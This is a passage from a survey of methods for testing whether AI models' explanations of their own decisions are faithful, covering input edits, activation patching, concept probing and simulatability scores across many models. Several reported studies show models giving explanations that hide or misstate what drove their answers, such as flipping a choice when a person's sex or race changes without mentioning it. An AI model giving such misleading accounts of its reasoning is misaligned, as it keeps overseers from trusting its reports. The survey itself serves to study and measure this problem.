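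The judge's decision can be difficult. In an example from the instructions, a model identifies a man as a doctor from his white coat and stethoscope, and the editor replaces the stethoscope with headphones. "Doctor" is still a sensible answer because of the coat. If the judge expects the answer to change, it will penalise an explanation that cited two real reasons. If it accepts "doctor", the explanation may get credit for citing the stethoscope even if the stethoscope didn't matter. Because every edit targets something the explanation cites, the test also does not check for influences the explanation leaves out, such as the background of the photograph.

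### Withholding the image or the text

Removing an entire input is a cruder change, but researchers don't have to decide which object or word to edit. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, September 2026) gave ten vision-language models half of the available information. The models had to answer a question, predict what they would answer with both halves, and say whether the half they had was sufficient. The researchers then supplied the missing half and compared the new answer with the prediction.

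The tasks were to identify a film's genres from its plot summary and poster, to solve two kinds of mathematical problem available as both text and image, and to answer questions about driving from two sets of three camera views. Each figure in the table is the median over the ten models and the two ways of withholding an input.

| Task | Predicted changes of answer | Actual changes of answer | Changes the model had flagged by calling its input insufficient |
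|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 13.9% |
| Parity of functions | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Maximum flow in a network | 0.0% | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Driving questions | 1.8% | 28.7% | 58.6% |

Answers changed more often than the models had predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. In the other two, no answers changed. Javadov and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. An answer about genres counted as changed if a single genre differed, but under a looser rule the median was still 62.9%. The prompt also included a sentence telling models that repeating their current answer was normal. Without that sentence, two models predicted changes for a median of 32.0% of films instead of 10.3%, still well below the actual rate.

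Some of this gap may come from the format of the question rather than from poor self-knowledge. A model that has not seen the poster has to predict the exact set of genres it will choose later. Its current set may be the best single guess even if there is a 70% chance that the set will change. The question about sufficiency avoids this problem, but the models still failed to flag most of the genre changes when asked it.

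Javadov and colleagues describe the models' claims of insufficiency as accurate but rare, though "accurate" overstates the result for film genres. When a model called its input insufficient on that task, the missing half changed its answer 77.6% of the time, but flagging inputs at random would have been right about 70% of the time because so many answers changed. The result on the driving questions was much stronger, with a median of 100% against a background rate of 28.7%, although that task has only 55 questions.

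The models also misdescribed answers they had given after seeing both the plot summary and the poster. For 48.8% of films, they claimed that the text alone would have led to the same genres and the poster alone would not. This was true for 25.5%. Neither input alone reproduced the answer for 38.0% of films, but the models reported this for only 14.3%. The models had already seen both inputs, so the difficulty of guessing an unseen poster's effect cannot explain these errors.

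### Whether these tests measure only self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests like these do not measure faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another without examining the computation that produced them. A model might use one set of internal components to answer and another to explain, yet have learned to keep the two outputs consistent. On this view, passing the tests shows only consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

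They also ran eight existing tests on 11 language models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task, and the results varied widely between tests. For Llama 2 7B on e-SNLI, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, passed some tests 100% of the time and others never. It largely ignored changes to its input, and an unchanged answer passes some tests and fails others. For example, a model passes one test if it ignores a suggested answer, but fails another if it ignores a mistake that researchers insert into its reasoning.

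This disagreement is a good reason not to treat the tests as interchangeable, but some of them may still measure an aspect of faithfulness. A model can mention an influential word without depending on its written reasoning, and the reverse is also possible.

The objection is strongest when a model passes the test. A failure can be direct evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. If changing only the postcode reverses the bank's decision, then the postcode affects that decision, whatever happens inside the classifier, and an explanation that presents salary as the only cause is false. The researchers have compared the explanation with the result of an experiment, not just with another statement by the model.

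How much passing a test can establish depends on what the explanation claims. "The postcode led to the rejection" is a claim about cause and effect, which can be tested by changing the input. Such tests can't confirm a claim about the method of calculation, such as "I multiplied the numbers", because a model that had memorised the answers could also pass them. Javadov and colleagues therefore claim only "behavioral faithfulness" and draw no conclusions about internal computation.

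Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP as a step towards examining the model's internal workings. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then calculates the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions. If the postcode and salary contribute 0.8 and 0.2 to the bank's decision, but 0.1 and 0.9 to the explanation, the score is 0.35, compared with 1 for identical proportions. On e-SNLI, Llama 2 7B scored −0.11 and its chat version 0.13. Mistral 7B scored −0.08 and its chat version 0.18.

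Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that CC-SHAP still measures self-consistency. Like the feature importance check by Wiegreffe and colleagues, it does not assess the explanation's content, so a false explanation can score well if it depends on the same words as the answer.

### Restoring internal states one at a time

Activation patching changes the model's internal state instead of only its input. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* used it for the causal test behind its comparison of faithfulness and plausibility. One of its examples has a premise about two girls in a room with blue curtains and asks whether it follows that they are in a room with red curtains. The right answer is no, but it becomes yes if "blue" in the premise changes to "red". The procedure is:

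1. Run the model on the original text and save its internal state for every word at every layer, or stage of processing.
2. Run it on the text with "red" in place of "blue".
3. Repeat the second run, but restore the saved state for one word at one layer.
4. Record how far the probability of the original answer recovers.

If "no" has a probability of 0.90 in the original run, 0.10 after the change and 0.60 with one state restored, that state has an effect of 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. Repeating this for every later word and layer maps which states affect the answer. The researchers made a second map for the explanation's text and calculated the cosine similarity between the two maps.

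The table shows average scores for Gemma 2 models before and after instruction tuning, with 100 examples per task.

| Parameters | Commonsense questions (CoS-E) | Natural language inference (e-SNLI) | Illogical statements (ComVE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.13 → 0.25 | 0.08 → 0.11 | −0.06 → 0.44 |
| 9 billion | 0.18 → 0.39 | 0.26 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 0.34 → 0.37 | 0.34 → 0.39 | 0.39 → 0.51 |

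Instruction-tuned models scored higher in all nine comparisons. CC-SHAP scores for the same models followed a different pattern. On the commonsense questions, the CC-SHAP score fell from 0.89 for the tuned model with 9 billion parameters to 0.15 for the one with 27 billion, while the patching score barely changed.

The paper argues that CC-SHAP is unreliable because Shapley values depend on texts with randomly hidden words. Its evidence comes from statements where replacing a few words had reversed the model's answer. After the replacement, Shapley values ranked those words above the rest in only 12% of cases, compared with nearly 95% for patching. But this comparison favours patching, because patching measures recovery from the replacement of those same words.

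Patching also requires the replacement to have as many tokens as the original, and it gives no information about words that come before the change. A more basic problem is that it compares where the model's computation took place, not what its explanation claimed. One Gemma model correctly answered "no" to the question about the curtains, then gave the false explanation that the sentence contained no information about their colour. That explanation scored 0.74, higher than any average in the table, even though the colour was what the test had changed.

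### Looking for the explanation's concepts inside the model

NeuroFaith, a method from Bhan and colleagues, does take the explanation's content into account. A second language model extracts the concepts the explanation cites. The researchers then look for each concept in the first model's internal states, and the score is the share of cited concepts they find to be important.

They applied this to two-step questions, such as naming the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The answer is Sweden, because Ingmar Bergman directed it. If the explanation cited Bergman, they translated the model's internal states into words and checked whether "Ingmar Bergman" appeared. When the model's answer was correct, the person or thing cited in the explanation appeared in 48% of cases for the smallest Gemma 2 model and 69% for the largest.

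This test is inconclusive whether or not it finds Bergman. The model may represent him without using him to reach the answer, and the translation may miss him when he is there. Bhan and colleagues suggest that models sometimes go straight from the film to the country. If so, an explanation that mentions Bergman would be correct but unfaithful.

For classification, they used a stronger test that removes a concept from the model's internal states. They represented a concept, such as "business", by averaging the states over texts that contain it and subtracting the average over texts that don't. They then subtracted increasing amounts of this difference from the states while the model processed a new text, and measured the effect on the probability of the text's label. The table gives the average share of cited concepts that mattered, for correct and incorrect labels.

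| Model | News topics, correct | News topics, incorrect | Legal clauses, correct | Legal clauses, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.0% | 92.3% | 56.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.0% | 72.4% | 53.0% | 31.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.6% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 84.4% |

Larger models were not consistently more faithful, and explanations of correct labels usually scored higher. These results assume that simple subtraction can isolate a concept without removing related ones, such as "business" without "economy". They also depend on which parts of the model the researchers chose to examine. The researchers kept only texts whose cited concepts they could detect in this way, so the results may not hold for explanations that cite subtler reasons.

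Bhan and colleagues also used the method to change explanations. They computed the average difference between the model's internal states for faithful and unfaithful explanations, then added it to the model's internal states while the model answered two-step questions. This made 9% to 11% of the unfaithful explanations faithful by NeuroFaith's own measure. Suppressing a pattern that other researchers had associated with deception made only about 4% of them faithful.

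Like the image-editing test, NeuroFaith checks only the concepts that an explanation cites. If salary has a small but measurable effect on the bank's decision and the postcode has a large one, the explanation "salary too low" still scores 100%.

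## Predicting the model's behaviour from its explanation

If the bank's classifier rejected an applicant because their salary was under 20,000, someone who reads that explanation should be able to predict its decision on a similar applicant who earns 25,000. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* states the general principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model behaves on related inputs. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs, and an explanation's value is how much it improves those predictions.

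Faithfulness leads to better predictions only under certain premises:

1. The model applies the same criteria to the related input as to the original one.
2. The observer can understand the explanation and apply it. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, point out that a printout of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful and useless to a person.
3. The observer could not have predicted the output equally well without the explanation.

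To infer faithfulness from better predictions, we must assume that the explanation helps only by describing the model's reasons. Most difficulties with these tests come from explanations that help in some other way.

### Explanations that give away the label

In the simplest test, the observer predicts the model's output on the same input that the explanation is about. Label leakage inflates the result, because an explanation that only restated the decision would get a perfect score. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a score that corrects for this. Its observer, called a simulator, is a language model trained to predict another model's outputs. For each example, the simulator predicts the output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together.

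An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator predicts the output correctly from the explanation alone. Within the leaking group, the researchers take the simulator's accuracy with both input and explanation and subtract its accuracy with the input alone. They do the same for the non-leaking group, then average the two differences:

LAS = ½ (gain on leaking explanations + gain on non-leaking explanations)

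Suppose the bank's classifier explains 100 decisions, with these results:

| | Leaking | Non-leaking | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Right from the application alone | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| Right from the application and explanation | 76 | 11 | 87 |
| Gain | 20/80 = 0.25 | −1/20 = −0.05 | 19/100 = 0.19 |

The unadjusted gain is 0.19, but the leakage-adjusted score is (0.25 − 0.05)/2 = 0.10. The adjusted score is lower because the explanations that did not reveal the decision made the simulator slightly worse, and they count for half of the score although they are only a fifth of the cases.

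Hase and colleagues do not treat leakage as a fault. They estimate that about 85% of human explanations leak the label in CoS-E, a dataset of commonsense questions, and about 97% do in e-SNLI. They compared human explanations with those from four model designs built on T5.

| Source of the explanation | CoS-E, simulator accuracy | CoS-E, LAS | e-SNLI, simulator accuracy | e-SNLI, LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
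| People | 90.1% | 14.7 | 98.4% | 4.3 |
| Explain every possible label, then choose one | 88.5% | 10.3 | 99.8% | 6.7 |
| Explain, then predict | 82.2% | 3.8 | 93.9% | 0.6 |
| One model for both tasks, explanation based on the label | 92.3% | −1.3 | 100.0% | 4.3 |
| One model for both tasks, explanation not based on the label | 81.1% | −7.1 | 93.7% | −15.8 |

On CoS-E, one design produced the highest simulator accuracy, higher even than human explanations did, but its adjusted score was negative. Its explanations mostly helped the simulator by revealing the answer. Neither BLEU nor crowdworkers' ratings correlated with the adjusted score. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the answer.

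The adjustment has weaknesses. When 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half the score, which helps explain why some of the e-SNLI scores have margins of error above four points. Hase and colleagues also did the simulator's task themselves on 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage agreed fairly well with the simulator's (a correlation of 0.53), but their scores for individual explanations agreed less (0.29).

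Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, object that the score depends on an outside model, so replacing the simulator could change the score of the same explanations. They also tested an explanation generator that received only the label, not the text or image it was supposed to explain. Its explanations scored 0.068, compared with 0.047 when the generator had all the information, although a faithfulness score should rank the label-only explanations lower.

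### Asking about a different input

Later tests use the explanation to predict what the model will do on a counterfactual input, an altered version of the original. The explanation is written before the model sees the altered input, so it cannot simply state the model's answer to it.

Sia and colleagues built the altered input from the explanation. If a model labels "The dog is barking at the girl" as entailed by a scene and explains that a dog is an animal, it should also label "The animal is barking at the girl" as entailed. This test needs no observer, but it works only for explanations that reduce to a simple logical relation between two terms.

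Chen and colleagues allowed a wider range of explanations. In one example, GPT-4 says that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it says that it is not. The explanation is sensible, but it gives the reader a false idea of how GPT-4 answers such questions.

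For each explanation, the researchers had language models write up to ten related questions. Annotators then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, and the researchers kept only the questions with an implied answer. Precision is the share of these questions on which the model gave the implied answer. Generality measures how varied the questions are, calculated as 1 minus their average similarity to one another. "People do not eat meat" has more varied implications than "Muslims do not eat pork", so it is more general, though it may be less precise.

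On yes/no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise overall than those written after it. The researchers did not measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation, which matters because someone who knows the facts can often guess what an accurate model will say. The content of the explanation did make a difference, since precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen.

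The annotators also rated how plausible each explanation was. Across four explanations of the same question, from two models and two prompting methods, the correlation between plausibility and precision was only 0.012. Annotators' plausibility ratings correlated with one another at 0.388, so noise in the ratings cannot explain the near-zero result. This result suggests that choosing the more convincing of two explanations does not help a reader predict the model. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* found that plausibility and faithfulness rose together, but it made a coarser comparison, between whole models.

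### Normalised simulatability gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds the missing baseline and applies the test to 18 newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using seven datasets. Six contain records about people and are used to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, whether an employee will leave, and whether a bank customer will open a savings product. In the seventh, Moral Machines, the task is to decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and someone will die either way.

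The procedure for one example is:

1. The model under test receives a description of a person, chooses one of two answers and explains it.
2. The researchers pick a similar description. For the six datasets of records, it is another record from the same data that differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original description, the first model's answer and the new description. It predicts the first model's answer to the new one.
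4. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation as well.
5. The first model answers the new question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

There were 1,000 pairs of descriptions from each dataset, 7,000 in all, and five predictor models. The score, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

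If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is 0.08 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.08/0.30 ≈ 0.27. This means the explanations removed 27% of the errors. A score of 1 would mean that they made every prediction right, and a negative score means that they made predictions worse.

This table shows eight of the 18 models. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

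| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
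| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations helped predict the behaviour of all 18 models, with NSG between 11% and 37%. NSG rose steadily with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones, and the highest score came from a small model, Gemma 3 4B.

NSG differed greatly between tasks, at 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas. On those dilemmas, all the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models had negative scores, and Gemma 3 12B's was −30.4%, so a predictor would have done better to ignore its explanations.

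A model that answers the same question differently on different runs cannot get a perfect score. The researchers estimated the highest possible NSG by sampling many answers and assuming a predictor that always chose the most likely one. The limit was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100% for both models.

### Whether any explanation would do

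An explanation might help predict a model's behaviour because it adds useful information about the task, whichever model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family.

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
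|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that she had been there for less than two years, while Sonnet's stressed her low salary and junior position given her age and degree. In the altered version, she had a higher degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, but Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors predicted both models' new answers correctly when they had each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

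The advantage of a model's own explanation over another model's was statistically significant in every family, and the paper attributes it to models' knowledge of their own workings. But the advantage is small. Another model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so most of the headline figure of 11% to 37% is not specific to the model that wrote the explanation. The shared part can still be true. For example, if two models both reject an applicant because of a low salary, either model's explanation is true of both.

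In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar pattern on questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and had GPT-5 mini predict their answers to a second question about the same passage. Explanations written after the answer raised the share of exact matches by only 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24. Llama 3's reasoning raised it by 24.0 points for Llama 3's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers, so about three quarters of the benefit came from information about the passage or the task. In one example, the reasoning nearly reveals the second answer because it includes the fact that the passage never mentions the office the question asks about.

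### Explanations that misled every predictor

For the ten models with published figures, all five predictors were wrong in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls the explanations in these cases "highly misleading". In one example, a car can continue into a barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

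In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married executive earned more than $50,000, citing mainly her occupation. It reversed the prediction when she was instead described as Black and divorced, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Across the income dataset, however, misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed than when they stayed the same. Changes in education and occupation raised the rate more.

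The term "highly misleading" is too strong for some of these cases. The definition requires that all five predictors be wrong with the explanation, but not that any of them were right without it. Each model also answered each question only once, so a single switch could be due to chance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *Would this change your answer?* by sampling 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one experiment, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only one of 30, a difference too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

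### What the observer already knows

An observer may predict the model's answer wrongly because they lack a fact, even though the explanation is true. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model's explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer needs to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to fill such gaps with ordinary human knowledge, which penalises a model that reasons consistently from a false assumption. Such gaps are less common when the inputs differ in only one or two features.

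A predictor that already knows more can also gain less from an explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Qwen 3 32B was the weakest predictor without explanations and improved from 65.0% to 76.9% with them. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, improved from 79.4% to 84.2%. The difference remains after normalising, with an NSG of 34% for Qwen and 23% for Gemini. The five predictors broadly agreed on which models had the more helpful explanations. The score is therefore better for comparing models under the same predictors than for stating how faithful a given model is.

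Reading a model's explanation may even make a more capable observer worse at predicting its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own unexpected behaviour, and found that the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A false explanation does less harm to a weak predictor, whose own prediction was less likely to be right.

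### Which inputs to ask about

If the bank's classifier used both salary and postcode, the explanation "salary too low" would still get a perfect score on altered applications that changed only the salary. The test can find the omission only if some of the applications change the postcode. Chen and colleagues generate their questions from the explanation and discard those it doesn't answer, so their precision score mainly tests what the explanation claims, as the image-editing test does. Tests that use real records can also find omissions, because any recorded feature may differ between records.

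Real records also avoid the unrealistic combinations that automatic edits can produce, such as an executive on an entry-level salary or a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. However, related features tend to change together in real records. If applicants from listed postcodes nearly always have low salaries, an observer who believes the explanation "salary too low" will usually predict the classifier's decisions correctly, even if the classifier uses only postcodes. Testing whether it uses salary or postcode requires an unusual applicant with a high salary and a listed postcode, and a sample of realistic records may not contain one.

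The score also depends on how far apart the two inputs are. For Qwen 3 32B, NSG fell steadily as the researchers allowed more features to differ. A bank checking whether its explanations hold for borderline applicants needs different inputs from one checking whether they hold for all applicants.

Anyone who can run the model on an altered input does not need to predict what it will do. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this, and regard prediction tests as a proxy for cases where the experiment is impossible, such as finding out whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Nobody knows how far a good score on these tests carries over to those cases.

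### Whether the warning about user performance applies

Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging faithfulness by user performance concerns people who are trying to find the right answer. In a simulatability test, people predict the model's answer, whether or not it is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat the two separately in their survey, where they list having people predict a model's decision from the input and the explanation as one way of applying the model assumption. Under this assumption, an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's.

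The heat map in their thought experiment, which highlights content words when the model is right and punctuation when it is wrong, would still score well on tests that use the original input, even though it describes nothing the model used. Suppose the model labels film reviews as positive or negative and is right 80% of the time. An observer who always judges the reviews correctly will match the model on 80% of them. With the map, the observer can switch to the opposite label whenever punctuation is highlighted, and match the model on 100%. The leakage adjustment does not remove this 20-point gain, because a highlighted comma doesn't reveal the label to someone who has not read the review.

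The random highlights would not help an observer predict the model's label for an altered review. The observer already knows the original label, and so whether the model was right, and the highlights contain no information about which changes would affect the label. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning therefore does not apply to tests in which observers predict the model's answer to a new input, provided the comparison is with an observer who has seen the original answer.

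A weaker version of the problem remains, because an explanation can show how stable a decision is without giving the reason for it. If the bank's classifier wrote "this was a clear-cut case" whenever small changes would not affect its decision, readers would predict its decisions better but learn nothing about the role of salary or postcodes. Explanations may have helped in this way in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. When a model's answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and in 12% to 20% with it. Some of that improvement may come from learning which features mattered, and some from text that made the original answer sound settled. Another model's explanation of the same answer can have the same effect, so the 2 to 4 points by which a model's own explanations outperformed another model's are stronger evidence of faithfulness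 than the full gain from having an explanation.

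## Models whose true reasons are known

In the tests described so far, researchers infer a model's reasons from its behaviour. They can instead choose the reason in advance, build or train a model to use it, and check whether the model's explanation includes it. If a bank trains a classifier to reject applicants from certain postcodes, and the training works, then "postcode" is the true explanation and "salary too low" is false.

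How much the experimenters know depends on how they planted the reason.

| What the experimenters make | Bank example | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Data with a planted cue | Applications in which the postcode predicts the right decision | Whether the trained classifier uses the postcode |
| A model with a trained and verified rule | A classifier trained to decide by postcode, then tested on applications that vary postcode and salary separately | How closely the classifier follows the rule |
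| A hand-wired network | A network whose weights someone has set so that only the postcode affects the output | Whether the results apply to networks that learn from data |

### A cue in the data may go unused

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) uses tables of artificial data generated from known probability distributions. The relationships between features can therefore be calculated exactly, but they don't show which features a model uses. Liu and colleagues distinguish explanations that are "true to the data" from those that are "true to the model". Suppose the bank's classifier uses only postcodes, and people in listed postcodes tend to earn less. A method that is true to the data attributes part of the decision to salary, because a low salary makes a listed postcode more likely. A method that is true to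 the model changes the salary while keeping the postcode fixed, finds no effect and attributes none of the decision to salary. Liu and colleagues recommend the second approach for explaining why a model denied a loan.

Experimenters can try to design image datasets in which only one part of each image indicates the label. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every kind of shape appeared on the same range of backgrounds, so the background did not help predict the label. The trained networks were about 99% accurate, and the researchers considered it reasonable to assume that they relied on the pixels of the shape.

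Such high accuracy shows that the networks used something about the shapes. But the reference explanation marks the whole shape, and a network might recognise a triangle from one corner. A heat map that highlighted only that corner would then be faithful but score lower.

*AttributionLab* makes this objection to synthetic data in general. It cites the Rashomon effect, in which many models are equally accurate but use different information. Its example is the trained network mentioned earlier, which reached 100% accuracy on its training images using only one of the two planted objects. An accurate explanation of this network would not have matched the designers' reference.

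### Clothing on photographic backgrounds

One response to the objection is to check which cue the network has learned. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of ten kinds of clothing onto small photographs. The task was to name the item, but they added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that tended to go with the item, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, compared with 10% by chance.

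They ran two checks on an ordinary image network. In the first, they compared its accuracy on test images with the same shortcut and on test images where the shortcut was random. As the shortcut became more reliable in training, accuracy rose on the former and fell on the latter, so the network must have been using it. In the second, they showed the network the clothing alone and the shortcut alone, and calculated

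foreground preference = accuracy on clothing alone − accuracy on shortcut alone

The result for the coloured square was negative at all three strengths, meaning that the network did better with the square than with the clothing. For backgrounds and tints, the network relied mostly on the clothing when the shortcut was weak and increasingly on the shortcut as it got stronger. The same planted background could therefore be a minor influence in one network and the main influence in another. Images with parts missing are unlike the training images, which makes the second check less certain but doesn't affect the first.

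Dembinsky and colleagues then tried to move the networks away from the shortcuts. Penalising heat maps that fell outside the clothing raised the share of the maps' weight on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on images that showed only the clothing raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. Because the researchers knew the shortcut, they could tell that penalising the maps had improved them more than it had improved the networks' behaviour.

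Knowing the shortcut also helped the researchers interpret a fall in faithfulness. In networks trained with a 95% reliable square, combining several of these training methods improved accuracy and the appearance of the maps, and made the networks rely more on clothing. But the maps scored lower than before on a faithfulness test that altered their highest-ranked pixels. The researchers suggest that the training shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it shifted the networks' decisions. The original networks' maps could score well on this test by highlighting the square, because those networks used it.

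### Setting the weights by hand

*AttributionLab* sets its networks' weights by hand instead of training them, which removes the uncertainty about what a network has learned. Its main network is designed to identify the most common colour among several coloured patches by detecting each colour and counting the matching pixels.

The detector uses ReLU, a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a whole number x, this formula gives 1 if x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise:

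G(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

To detect the exact number N, the network calculates ReLU(G(x, N − 1) − G(x, N)), which is 1 only when x equals N. A pixel's colour is three numbers, for red, green and blue. The network runs one detector for each, adds the results, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU again. This gives 1 if all three numbers match and 0 otherwise. Later layers add up the matches for each colour.

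Every pixel in a patch matters equally, and the designers know whether it counts for or against a given answer. They compared this ground truth with the output of several post-hoc methods, requiring an F1 score of at least 0.5 to pass. DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their influence wrong. LIME's result depended on the program used to divide the image into regions. Integrated gradients, which compares an image with a blank one, passed when the blank image had the true background colour, a very dark grey, but failed when it was black.

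A method that fails on this network does not work on all networks of that general type. Passing is much weaker evidence, because the method may still fail on another network. The designers acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one.

Hand-wiring is also less useful for studying self-explanations. Someone could add an output labeled "most pixels are orange" to the network, but its accuracy would depend on how they wired it. To find out whether a model learns to report its reasons, experimenters have to train it to use a known reason and let it produce the report itself.

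### Planting preferences in a language model

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They invented 100 decision contexts, each pairing a character with a type of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options in each context differed in five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height.

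For every context, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100. A positive weight meant that the character wanted more of the attribute, and a negative weight meant less. The character chose the option with the higher total:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

where w is the weight and a is the attribute's value after rescaling. Suppose Macbeth's weight is −80 for floor area and 30 for ceiling height, and two condos are otherwise the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first condo has 0.9 for area and 0.5 for height, so it scores −72 + 15 = −57. The second has 0.4 and 0.9, and scores −32 + 27 = −5. Macbeth takes the second, although most people would probably want the extra space.

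The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) each model on 50 choices from each context. None of these 5,000 examples included the target weights they had drawn. They then had the model make 50 new choices per context and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best accounted for those choices. These estimates are the learned weights.

To obtain reports, the researchers gave the model ten more pairs of options in each context and asked it to state only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. Each request was a separate conversation, so the model could not infer the weights from its earlier choices. They then averaged the ten answers.

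The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights and target weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and learned weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports from the original model and the fine-tuned model's learned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The third row is a control for the possibility that a fine-tuned model might keep some ordinary preferences, such as for a larger condo, and report them correctly by common sense. The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the weights. If common sense explained the result, those reports should have been about as accurate as the fine-tuned models' reports.

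### Why learned weights are the reference

Suppose the target weight for floor area is −80, but the model has kept part of its usual preference for large homes and chooses as if the weight were −20. The faithful report is −20. If researchers scored reports against the target, the model would get full marks for reporting −80, the weight they tried to teach it, even though it doesn't decide that way. The bank would make the same mistake if it assumed that its classifier followed the intended postcode rule exactly.

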